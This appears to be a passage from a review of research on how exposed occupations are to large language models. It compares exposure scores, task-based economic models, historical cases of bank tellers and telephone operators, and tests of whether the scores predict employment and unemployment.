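The evidence that exposure has moved to socio-cognitive work is stronger than the evidence that it has moved to well-paid work. Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure. The exposed group earned 47% more on average. About 17% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group, and the share of women was 16 percentage points higher. Felten and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between exposure and wages across 708 occupations.

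Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between applicability and wages. They suspect that some earlier researchers got stronger results because they weighted every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. Sales and office support employ millions of people on modest pay, and both score highly. In the 2023 ratings, customer service representatives belong to a group of occupations with a median income of about $38,000.

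These results are compatible. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the two ends of the scale, and the bottom end consists largely of cooks, dishwashers and others in low-paid physical jobs. Such a comparison can produce a large pay gap even if pay varies widely among exposed workers. Exposure to LLMs seems to depend mainly on whether a job consists of handling information, and such jobs range from data entry to law.

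### Research by the companies that sell the models

Much of this research comes from companies that sell AI products. Three of the four researchers behind *GPTs are GPTs* worked at OpenAI, everyone behind the two Copilot studies worked at Microsoft, and Massenkoff and McCrory's study is Anthropic's own. These companies benefit if customers believe that AI is useful for a wide range of work. Counts and colleagues, for example, describe the activities with little Copilot use as a "next frontier" for the technology.

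Only the companies have the usage logs, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. However, Webb, Felten, Raj and Seamans, who all worked at universities, also found that AI exposes skilled mental work more than physical work. Commercial interest is therefore a better reason to doubt how high the scores are than to doubt which occupations score highest.

### What the 2023 ratings now miss

The 2023 ratings understate what LLMs can do today. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year. Reading a long report, looking up recent facts or searching a company's files counted as E2, because each needed software that someone still had to build. General-purpose AI products now do all three.

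In the worked example, an agent that can search the company's records might move "analysing what users need" from E2 to E1. The developer's score would then rise from 0.43 to 0.57, even if AI had become no better at conferring with engineers. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the Copilot scores from 2024 are out of date for the same reason.

Models also need much less supervision. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, Claude could work on its own for hours. The company found that when people produced blog posts and articles in its chat and office products, the median conversation took 13 rounds, while the median session for the same work in Claude Code, its programming agent, contained a single human prompt.

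Anthropic also surveyed its users in April 2026 and matched about 9,700 of them to their usage records. It asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People in occupations with higher exposure scores reported larger shares, and the shares were generally larger than their occupations' observed exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

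These respondents know their own jobs better than a hired rater does, but they are far from typical workers. Roughly 30% were in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of Americans, and Anthropic left out people who rarely use Claude. People with at least 15 years in their line of work put the share of it that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the particular situation.

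Actual use is still well below what was rated possible even in 2023. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings imply that LLMs could speed up 94% of the work, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered only 33%. They agree with the 2023 raters that an LLM could speed up authorising repeat prescriptions and sending the details to a pharmacy, for example, but they had never seen anyone use Claude for this. They suggest that the law, specialised software and the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using AI for tasks it could do.

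## The view that exposure does not decide who loses work

Economists who hold this view argue that the same level of exposure can shrink one occupation, reshape another and enlarge a third. The outcome depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall, which tasks machines take over and what work remains for people.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of this argument builds on a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018 and extended in 2019. They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which an employer can assign to workers or machines. In their model, a new technology affects demand for labour in three ways.

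The displacement effect is direct. If software matches invoices with orders, a bookkeeping firm needs fewer hours of clerks' time for each client. The productivity effect works in the other direction. As Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation*, replacing labour with machines reduces costs. When bookkeeping becomes cheaper, small businesses that used to do their own accounts may start paying for it, and existing clients have more money to spend on other things.

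The third effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Someone has to set up the bookkeeping software and investigate the payments it flags. New tasks can also appear in unrelated industries. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

Because these effects pull in different directions, a machine's productivity is not enough to predict employment, as Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) note in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. New tasks elsewhere may also keep total employment steady while the clerks' own occupation shrinks.

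### How demand changes the result

The productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 2%. If the elasticity stays constant, employment after automation, relative to employment before, is

$$\frac{E_1}{E_0}=\ell\,p^{-\eta}$$

Here $\ell$ is the labour needed per unit of output and $p$ is the price, both relative to their old levels, and $\eta$ is the elasticity, written as a positive number.

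Suppose software cuts the time clerks spend on each client by 40% and costs the firm almost nothing. If wages were three-quarters of the firm's costs and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 30%.

| Elasticity of demand | Clients served | Clerks employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.22 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm cuts more than a quarter of its clerk jobs, and with an elasticity of 2 it adds about a fifth more. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.43. The clerks' exposure is the same in all three cases.

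The result also depends on whether competition makes the firm lower its price. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price stays at 1, the number of clients doesn't change and employment falls to 0.6 whatever the elasticity. Demand can also eventually stop growing, because a business that already has accurate accounts has little reason to buy more bookkeeping, even at a much lower price.

### Bank tellers after the cash machine

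Bank tellers are the usual example of an exposed occupation that did not shrink. James Bessen of Boston University discussed his data on tellers and cash machines in *Toil and Technology* (2015). As cash machines spread, the number of US tellers held steady and even rose slightly, according to Conversable Economist (2015), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor.

*What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a column from the syndicate Creators, gives figures for this. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers needed at the average urban branch from about 20 to about 13. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks could open them in places where they would previously have lost money, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Together, these changes would have left urban branches with about 7% fewer tellers, so they cannot fully explain the growth in teller jobs. US states and Congress were also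 relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, which makes it hard to say how much of the expansion was due to the machines.

Bessen writes that the teller's job also changed, with handling cash becoming less important and dealing with people more important, because tellers who knew their customers could help sell them profitable financial products.

The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2025). The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has declined by nearly 30% since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13% by 2035.

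The chief economist of Vanguard, an investment company, blames mobile banking for much of this. He argues in Fortune (2026) that the cash machine automated a task, whereas mobile banking automated most of the trip to the bank. The share of customers who said branches were their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

The elasticity formula fits the first half of this history much better than the second. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Banking apps made customers want fewer branch visits, whatever the price. Tellers, like the lamplighters in Frey and Osborne's example, lost work because a new system made much of it unnecessary, including tasks that no machine could do at the counter.

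### Telephone operators after mechanical switching

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. This was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies replaced most local operators in over half the US network with mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves.

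Telephone companies introduced dial service one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, got it in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used these differences in timing to study more than 2,800 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940.

After a city introduced dialling, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. Those jobs had made up about 2% of this group's employment. Because operators changed jobs often, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the loss may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of young women in the most affected age groups.

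Cheaper calls could hardly have preserved operators' jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that mechanical switching cut the labour needed for each call to 30% of its old level but cut the price only to 95%. The price elasticity of demand would have to be above 23 to keep the same number of operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the switches raised productivity little in the wider economy, so the productivity effect was weak there too.

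To find out what happened to the operators themselves, the researchers used family-history records to follow women from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that introduced dialling with operators in cities that did not, and both groups with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators from the automated cities were:

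- about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a fall of roughly a third;
- about 4 percentage points less likely to be working at all, or 7 points among those who had been over 25;
- if still working, about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

Few of the operators found other jobs in the telephone industry or ran switchboards for other employers. The pay results are based on the typical earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record individual pay.

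Younger women who entered the labour market later did much better. Their overall employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries locally, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. They found no sign that wages fell, although wage data for the period are limited. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

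The history therefore supports the argument about new tasks, but it is no reassurance to people already in an exposed job. Automation eliminated most of the jobs in one occupation without lowering employment among the next generation. But many of the women who had held those jobs lost work or status, which a study of total employment would have missed.

### Whether the machine takes the expert tasks

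Automation can make an occupation easier or harder to enter, depending on which tasks remain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both groups did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, so most exposure measures would predict similar futures for them.

Computers mainly took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work involved more problem-solving and required more training. Computers took over some of the harder tasks of inventory clerks, such as checking records and calculating prices, and left them with more counting, stocking and weighing.

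In the model, a worker with expertise $e_i$ can do task $t$ only if $e_i\ge t$, and must be able to do every task in the job that has not been automated. Automating the hardest tasks lets in people who could not have done the job before, which raises employment and holds down wages. Automating the easy tasks makes the job more specialised, so wages should rise and employment fall, relative to the average for all occupations.

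The two kinds of clerk followed this pattern between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay after inflation rose from about $13 to $18. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, but their pay fell from about $14 to $12.

Autor and Thompson found the same relationship across 303 occupations. They rated a task as requiring more expertise if its description used words that are rare in ordinary writing and closely tied to one field, such as masonry or engineering. They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Apart from this relationship, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

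The employment prediction is the less convincing half of the theory. If every clerk had to be able to do all the tasks, removing the easy tasks would not disqualify anyone. But some clerks probably did little except post entries and could not do the harder work that remained. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a simpler explanation, that productivity rose until employers needed no more of the clerks' output.

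*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, which could raise the barriers to some elite occupations while opening others to people with less training. For a software developer, the outcome would depend on whether writing code is one of the job's expert tasks or a supporting task for someone whose main expertise is design.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Average exposure treats a job's tasks as separate, but a mistake in one can ruin the result of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so if one task has a quality of zero, the whole product is worthless. The name comes from an earlier economic theory named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

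A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks in a job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
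| None | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| One | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Two | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |
| All three | None | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

Once machines do two of the tasks, the worker adds 16 to the 8 that machines could produce alone. This is twice what the worker contributed before automation, even though two-thirds of the original job has gone. To replace the worker on the last task without losing output, the machine would need a quality of 6, the same as a person who spends all day on it.

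Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores built by adding up tasks will overstate displacement in jobs like this. However, an employer may automate several tasks at once, so change can come suddenly even if the technology improves gradually. More output per worker also doesn't guarantee more jobs, because customers have to want the extra output.

Other researchers reach a similar conclusion in different ways. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. Employers may therefore gain little from automating the first few tasks in a related group, and much more from automating the rest. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study neighbouring steps that AI can run as an unbroken chain, and also find that gains from better AI can be uneven.

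Telephone switching shows how such links can delay automation. Inventors developed mechanical switches in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting them only in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2023), Feigenbaum and Gross explain that operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. AT&T first had to adapt both the technology and its organisation, and even then the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets.

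### Average and concentrated exposure

Two jobs with the same average exposure can also differ in how that exposure is spread. Suppose each job has four equally important tasks. In the first job, AI can do half the work in every task. In the second, it can do all of two tasks and none of the other two. Both jobs score 0.5, but workers in the second can shift their time to the two tasks AI can't do.

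Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether this matters. They used online CVs to identify employees who built AI applications for their own firms, and used language models to extract what each application did. They compared these descriptions with O\*NET tasks to estimate each occupation's exposure within each firm. Their examples of the two extremes are a customer service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's work, and software that files expense reports, which affects a small part of many jobs.

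Firms that adopt AI may have grown differently even without it. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year. When those universities produced more AI graduates, the firms that recruited there could adopt AI more easily, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of exposure raised it by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss. Highly paid occupations had the most exposure, yet their share of total employment rose slightly relative to that of low-paid, less exposed occupations. Food preparation workers had little exposure but lost employment share because their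 employers were less likely to adopt AI and grew more slowly.

These results mostly concern AI before LLMs, since the adoption data end in 2023, and they miss firms that bought their AI from outside suppliers. But in *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compared patents with the tasks of US occupations from the mid-nineteenth century onwards. They also found that average exposure reduced employment growth and that concentrated exposure partly offset this, except between 1880 and 1920, when the census changed many of its occupational definitions.

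Liu and colleagues also found that exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment before the computer era, but with falling employment after the 1960s. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout.

### OpenAI's four paths

OpenAI has tried to classify jobs according to this view. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 US occupations by their exposure to LLMs, whether they need a human worker, and how strongly demand for their output responds to price. A job may need a human because the work is physical, because the law requires someone to take responsibility, or because the service depends on a relationship. The examples below come mainly from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

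| Path | Share of US jobs | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, weak or uncertain growth in demand | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, some bookkeepers |
| Reorganise | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little growth in demand | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough growth in demand | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
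| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in one direction | Electricians, roofers, many food-service workers |

A job on the second path can still lose workers. If AI lets each lawyer handle more cases and demand for legal work hardly grows, firms need fewer lawyers, even though the law still requires a lawyer for the work.

The weakest part of Richmond's analysis is the measure of demand. Richmond used an OpenAI model to estimate how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price of each occupation's output fell by 10%. Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with economic research, but the model's elasticity for teachers was 0.3 to 0.45, while the Wisconsin study cited for comparison found 0.72. Richmond also used an OpenAI model to classify which occupations need a person.

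Small changes in these judgements can move an occupation to a different path. OpenAI's article lists software developers among the jobs that will reorganise, but Richmond's report rates demand for their work among the most elastic. Morningstar, a financial news and research company, took the report to mean that software engineering could grow.

OpenAI has an interest in the result, since a framework in which many exposed jobs change or grow is good publicity for a company that sells AI. Richmond says, however, that the categories are not forecasts and that the framework may overstate the risk of replacement. ChatGPT use is highest in the group at risk of automation, and the report treats this as support for its classification. But observed use covers 23.8% of work time in that group and 22.7% in the group expected to grow, so it distinguishes exposed jobs from unexposed ones much better than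 it distinguishes between these two groups.

### Can these conditions excuse any outcome?

With so many conditions, someone could explain almost any outcome after the event. If an occupation shrinks, they can say that demand was inelastic or that the machine took the wrong tasks, and if it grows, they can say the opposite. For years people cited tellers as proof that automation creates jobs, but now they cite them as a warning. The conditions are useful only if they can predict changes in employment in advance.

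Testing the demand explanation means estimating the elasticity first, then checking prices as well as jobs. If the price falls as expected and the elasticity is above the break-even point, but employment still drops, something in the explanation is wrong. A banking app would cause this kind of failure by changing what customers want. The formula can't predict that change, which is a serious limitation over ten or twenty years.

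Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that pay and employment will move in opposite directions when automation changes the expertise a job requires. If an occupation loses mainly easy tasks and its relative pay falls, that counts against the theory. Average pay is an imperfect test, though, because it also rises if the worst-paid workers leave and everyone else's pay stays the same. Following the pay of the workers who stay would be a better test.

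If tasks depend on one another as Gans and Goldfarb suggest, employment should change little while the important bottlenecks remain, and may then fall abruptly. A steady decline in proportion to average exposure would be evidence against this view. Testing it is difficult because the bottlenecks have to be identified in advance. Otherwise, whichever task workers kept longest can be called the important one.

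The argument about concentration is the easiest to test, because researchers can calculate both the average and the spread of exposure from existing task scores. If the argument is right, occupations with more concentrated exposure should do better than others with the same average exposure. Hampole and colleagues found this difference, and so did Liu and colleagues.

Under OpenAI's framework, jobs at higher automation risk should eventually do worse than exposed jobs expected to grow. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in both groups, and by 0.6 points in jobs expected to see less immediate change. Two years may be too short for a fair test, and unemployment is only one part of the employment record since 2022. Richmond also grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation, which leaves out anyone still looking for a first job.

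## Whether exposure scores predict which occupations shrink

OpenAI's framework is too new to judge, but older forecasts can now be checked. In 2009, the economist Alan Blinder rated how easily employers could move US jobs abroad and estimated that about a quarter were vulnerable. Massenkoff and McCrory, citing a 2019 review by the economist Adam Ozimek, report in their Anthropic study that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

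Blinder's ratings resemble exposure scores because they describe which jobs employers could move offshore, without considering whether moving them would be profitable. As a list of shrinking occupations, the ratings would have been mostly wrong, since most of the jobs rated vulnerable didn't shrink. Their growth doesn't prove that the ratings were useless, because these jobs might have grown even faster without offshoring.

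Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" lasts until about 2033, so their forecast could still come true, but the early results are poor. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) notes that the Brookings Institution, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the OECD have all used exposure scores without observing a significant fall in employment in high-exposure occupations. The paper also compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities with unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020 and finds that they explain 0.1% of the variation.

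### Official projections

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure of observed exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional exposure. At that rate, an occupation with 75% exposure, such as computer programming, would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. The 2023 ratings alone had no such link with the projections.

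This agreement is weak support for the usage-based measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already allows for the likely effects of AI in its projections, so the agreement may only show that two groups of analysts expect the same thing. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that past projections were right about the direction of change but added little to a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) helps explain why the 2023 ratings showed no link with employment change. It scored occupations on 16 tasks that AI could affect and matched the scores with official projections for 2023 to 2033. Among the exposed occupations, accountants, engineers and information security analysts were expected to grow, while data entry keyers, payroll clerks and customer service representatives were expected to shrink. When some exposed occupations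 grow and others shrink, the changes can cancel out in an average across them.

All six of these occupations rely mainly on socio-cognitive skills, but the shrinking ones involve more routine work. Frey and Osborne's ratings also fit accountants poorly, because they rated accountants almost as likely to be automated as bookkeeping clerks.

### The government's exposure categories

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five existing measures. Some measure what AI could do, and others measure how people use it. The bureau converted each measure to percentile ranks, took the median rank for each occupation and used a clustering method to sort 831 occupations into four categories.

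The categories are based on ranks, so they show only whether an occupation is more exposed than others. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, none would change category. The bureau also warns that the categories don't estimate adoption or worker replacement and don't separate automation from augmentation. The measures of what AI could do reflect technology from mid-2023 or earlier. All five sources treat the parts of a job as independent, so they leave out the bottlenecks that Gans and Goldfarb consider decisive.

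California's employment agency says in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* that it is working to combine measures like these with state employment data. This is a sensible use, because the agency can then check whether employment in the exposed occupations is changing.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

The number of exposed workers also depends on $\delta$, the weight a score gives to tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or image understanding. The 2023 benchmark uses a $\delta$ of ½. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the benchmark and their own seven-model index with other values of $\delta$.

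The table scores a bookkeeping clerk with three different weights. The shares of work and the labels are invented.

| Clerk's task | Share of work | Exposure | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=½$ | $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking figures and postings | 0.35 | Direct | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Matching order forms with invoices | 0.30 | Needs software | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Preparing payroll | 0.20 | Needs software | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
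| Operating copy machines | 0.15 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Occupation's score** | 1.00 | | **0.35** | **0.60** | **0.85** |

Mouchel and colleagues count workers as exposed if their occupation scores above 0.5. The clerk's score passes that line once $\delta$ exceeds 0.3, and all 1.6 million US bookkeeping clerks then join the count at once. Across the whole economy, the effect is very large:

| Weight $\delta$ | 2023 benchmark | New index, not fitted to Claude use | New index, fitted to Claude use |
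|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The benchmark count changes most because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the class that depends on software or images. The seven newer models put 12% to 24% there, and six of them rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. The weight also affects how occupations rank. The rank correlation between the benchmark and the fitted index is 0.92 with a weight of ½ but 0.54 with a weight of 0.

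The models' inputs and instructions also affect the results. The count from the unfitted index fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million when the models received news, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions and were told to split up each task. Even at the usual weight, some occupations have very different scores in the fitted index and the benchmark. The score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21.

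Mouchel and colleagues are right that data can't determine how much weight unbuilt software should get in a measure of current exposure. But researchers who want to predict a specific outcome, such as AI use or job loss, can test which weight predicts it best.

### Comparing the scores with what workers do

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) provide data for one such test. They surveyed US workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people of working age in each round. Each worker saw the ten most important activities in their occupation, picked the ones they did and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for.

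| Exposure score | Variation in AI use between occupations explained |
|---|---|
| 2023 ratings, weight 0 | 4.5% |
| Webb | 22.8% |
| 2023 ratings, weight ½ | 40.2% |
| 2023 ratings, weight 1 | 49.6% |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 index | 52.9% |

A sixth score, a 2018 rating of how suitable work is for machine learning, explained only 0.6%. The 2023 ratings predict use best when software-dependent tasks get full credit, perhaps because much of that software now exists. With Claude's usage data, however, ½ is the weight of the same three that produces the highest correlation with the benchmark, at 0.640, compared with 0.582 for full credit. The best weight therefore depends on what researchers want to predict, and neither comparison involves job loss.

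Bick and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to predict generative AI use, and their largest errors were overestimates for clerical occupations. They predicted that 54% of receptionists would use it, but only 8% did. The predicted and surveyed rates were 52% and 18% for tellers, 61% and 30% for customer service representatives, and 56% and 27% for data entry keyers. They suggest that confidentiality rules, standardised procedures and limited technical skills may limit clerical workers' use of the technology.

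However, low use by clerical workers doesn't mean their jobs are safe. If a company's chatbot answers its customers, the remaining representatives may never use AI themselves. A survey of people in work also misses anyone who has lost their job. Customer service ranks second in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, largely because businesses send this work to Claude through their own software.

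Workers in some occupations reported so much more use of generative AI than predicted that the results are hard to believe. About 61% of construction equipment operators reported using it, compared with a prediction of 20%. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so chance probably explains some of the most surprising results.

Usage logs don't provide a clear standard either. Bick and colleagues compared their task-level results with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four measures was below 0.4. One reason is that the companies see the conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer's work on a contract is logged as editing rather than legal work. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which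 O\*NET lists that activity.

### Why the scores disagree

Frank and colleagues compared about a dozen measures published since 2003 and found that, on average, one explained only 11% of the variation in another. Some disagreement is reasonable because the measures cover different technologies. Sartor and colleagues, like Webb, find that low-paid occupations are the most exposed to robots. Frank and colleagues also included the share of workers with a degree, which doesn't measure technology.

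Models can disagree about exposure even when they apply the same rules. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each applied the 2023 rubric, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models agreed fairly well on purely physical and purely linguistic work. They disagreed most about supervisors and occupations that combine mental and physical tasks, so exposure scores are probably least reliable for jobs such as nursing.

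### Asking workers to judge AI's output

Researchers can also have AI do the work and ask people who know the job whether the result is good enough. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, did this for more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks. They wrote realistic examples of each task, had LLMs complete them and collected over 60,000 ratings from workers with experience in the relevant occupation. The workers used a nine-point scale to rate how a manager would judge each answer, and a score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

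Across 41 models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The share of sufficient answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. This almost reverses the usual exposure ranking, but the study covers only tasks with a substantial text component. An LLM may write a good maintenance report without being able to repair anything, and writing reports may be a small part of a mechanic's job.

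These figures are also a poor guide to the best current models, since the data include many older and smaller ones. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of text-based work, rather than suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another. Employment could still change suddenly if tasks depend on one another, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model.

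Collecting so many ratings is expensive, so researchers often use LLMs as judges instead. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 versions of an LLM judge with 4,501 of the worker ratings. In their example, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but three are usable according to the worker's ratings and none according to the judge's.

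Real judges had the same problem. All 33 judges ranked pairs of answers better than chance, although the best got only about 66% right. Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. In 68.7% of occupations, workers accepted most of the sampled answers. The strictest judge, based on Claude Opus 4.7, accepted most of them in 0.3% of occupations.

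Lyu and Thompson could correct a judge's overall acceptance rate by fitting it to worker ratings, but a constant guess fitted to the same ratings was about as accurate. The workers' ratings are also noisy. Each answer had only one rating, and when they split an occupation's ratings in half, the two halves' averages were barely related. The ratings are therefore better evidence about broad groups of work than about single occupations.

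These results don't carry over directly to exposure scores, because models that rate exposure are given a description of a task rather than a finished answer. But the results are consistent with a pattern in those scores: different models' rankings of occupations by exposure often match much more closely than their estimates of how many workers are exposed.

### Testing the scores against unemployment

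Frank and colleagues tested the scores against an outcome that matters directly to workers. From state unemployment insurance offices, they obtained monthly counts of people receiving benefits, grouped by their last occupation. They then calculated the unemployment risk of occupation group $k$ in state $s$ and month $t$:

$$r_{k,s,t}=\frac{U_{k,s,t}}{U_{k,s,t}+E_{k,s,t}}$$

$U$ is the number of people receiving benefits and $E$ is the number employed. With 50 recipients and 950 people in work, the unemployment risk is 5%. Frank and colleagues argue that employment figures miss some of the harm to workers, because an occupation can grow while employers replace existing workers with people who have different skills. In their data, an occupation's share of employment correlated only weakly with its unemployment risk (−0.13).

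The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk. Combining all the scores raised this to 29.8%. A model based on education, skills, state and time of year explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment and that no single score is enough.

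The evidence that a single score is inadequate is stronger than the evidence that technology caused the unemployment. The data cover 2010 to 2020, before LLMs were in common use, yet the combined model includes the 2023 LLM ratings. If those ratings help to predict unemployment in 2012, they must reflect some feature of the occupations other than LLM use. Exposure to robots has one of the largest positive coefficients, but this could partly reflect seasonal layoffs in outdoor physical work.

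The data also sort occupations into only about two dozen broad groups. With a dozen scores and a set of skill measures, a model can identify each group and learn its usual unemployment rate. Testing the model on new data doesn't solve this problem if the same groups appear in both the training and test sets. Some coefficients also have the opposite sign from what we would expect if automation simply raised unemployment. In the full model, a higher automation probability from Frey and Osborne is associated with lower unemployment risk.

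### What a fair test would require

A useful score should improve on the forecast that an occupation will continue its existing trend. Researchers could test this with a simple regression:

$$\Delta\ln E_k=a+b\,\varepsilon_k+c\,g_k+u_k$$

Here $\Delta\ln E_k$ is employment growth in occupation $k$ after the technology arrives, $\varepsilon_k$ is its exposure, $g_k$ is its earlier growth rate and $u_k$ is the error. If exposure predicts decline, $b$ should be negative. If bookkeeping employment was falling by 2% a year before LLMs and kept falling at that rate afterwards, a high exposure score would seem to predict the decline, but the earlier trend would have predicted the same decline.

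The researchers should fix the score, the weight $\delta$ and the period before they see the results. They should also run the regression on years before the technology existed. If an LLM score predicts employment changes in the 2010s equally well, it is measuring something other than the effect of LLMs. To check that the result isn't specific to certain jobs, they should estimate the regression on some occupations and use it to predict changes in others. They also need to account for other events that hit exposed industries when the technology arrived, such as a rise in interest rates or a fall in demand after the pandemic.

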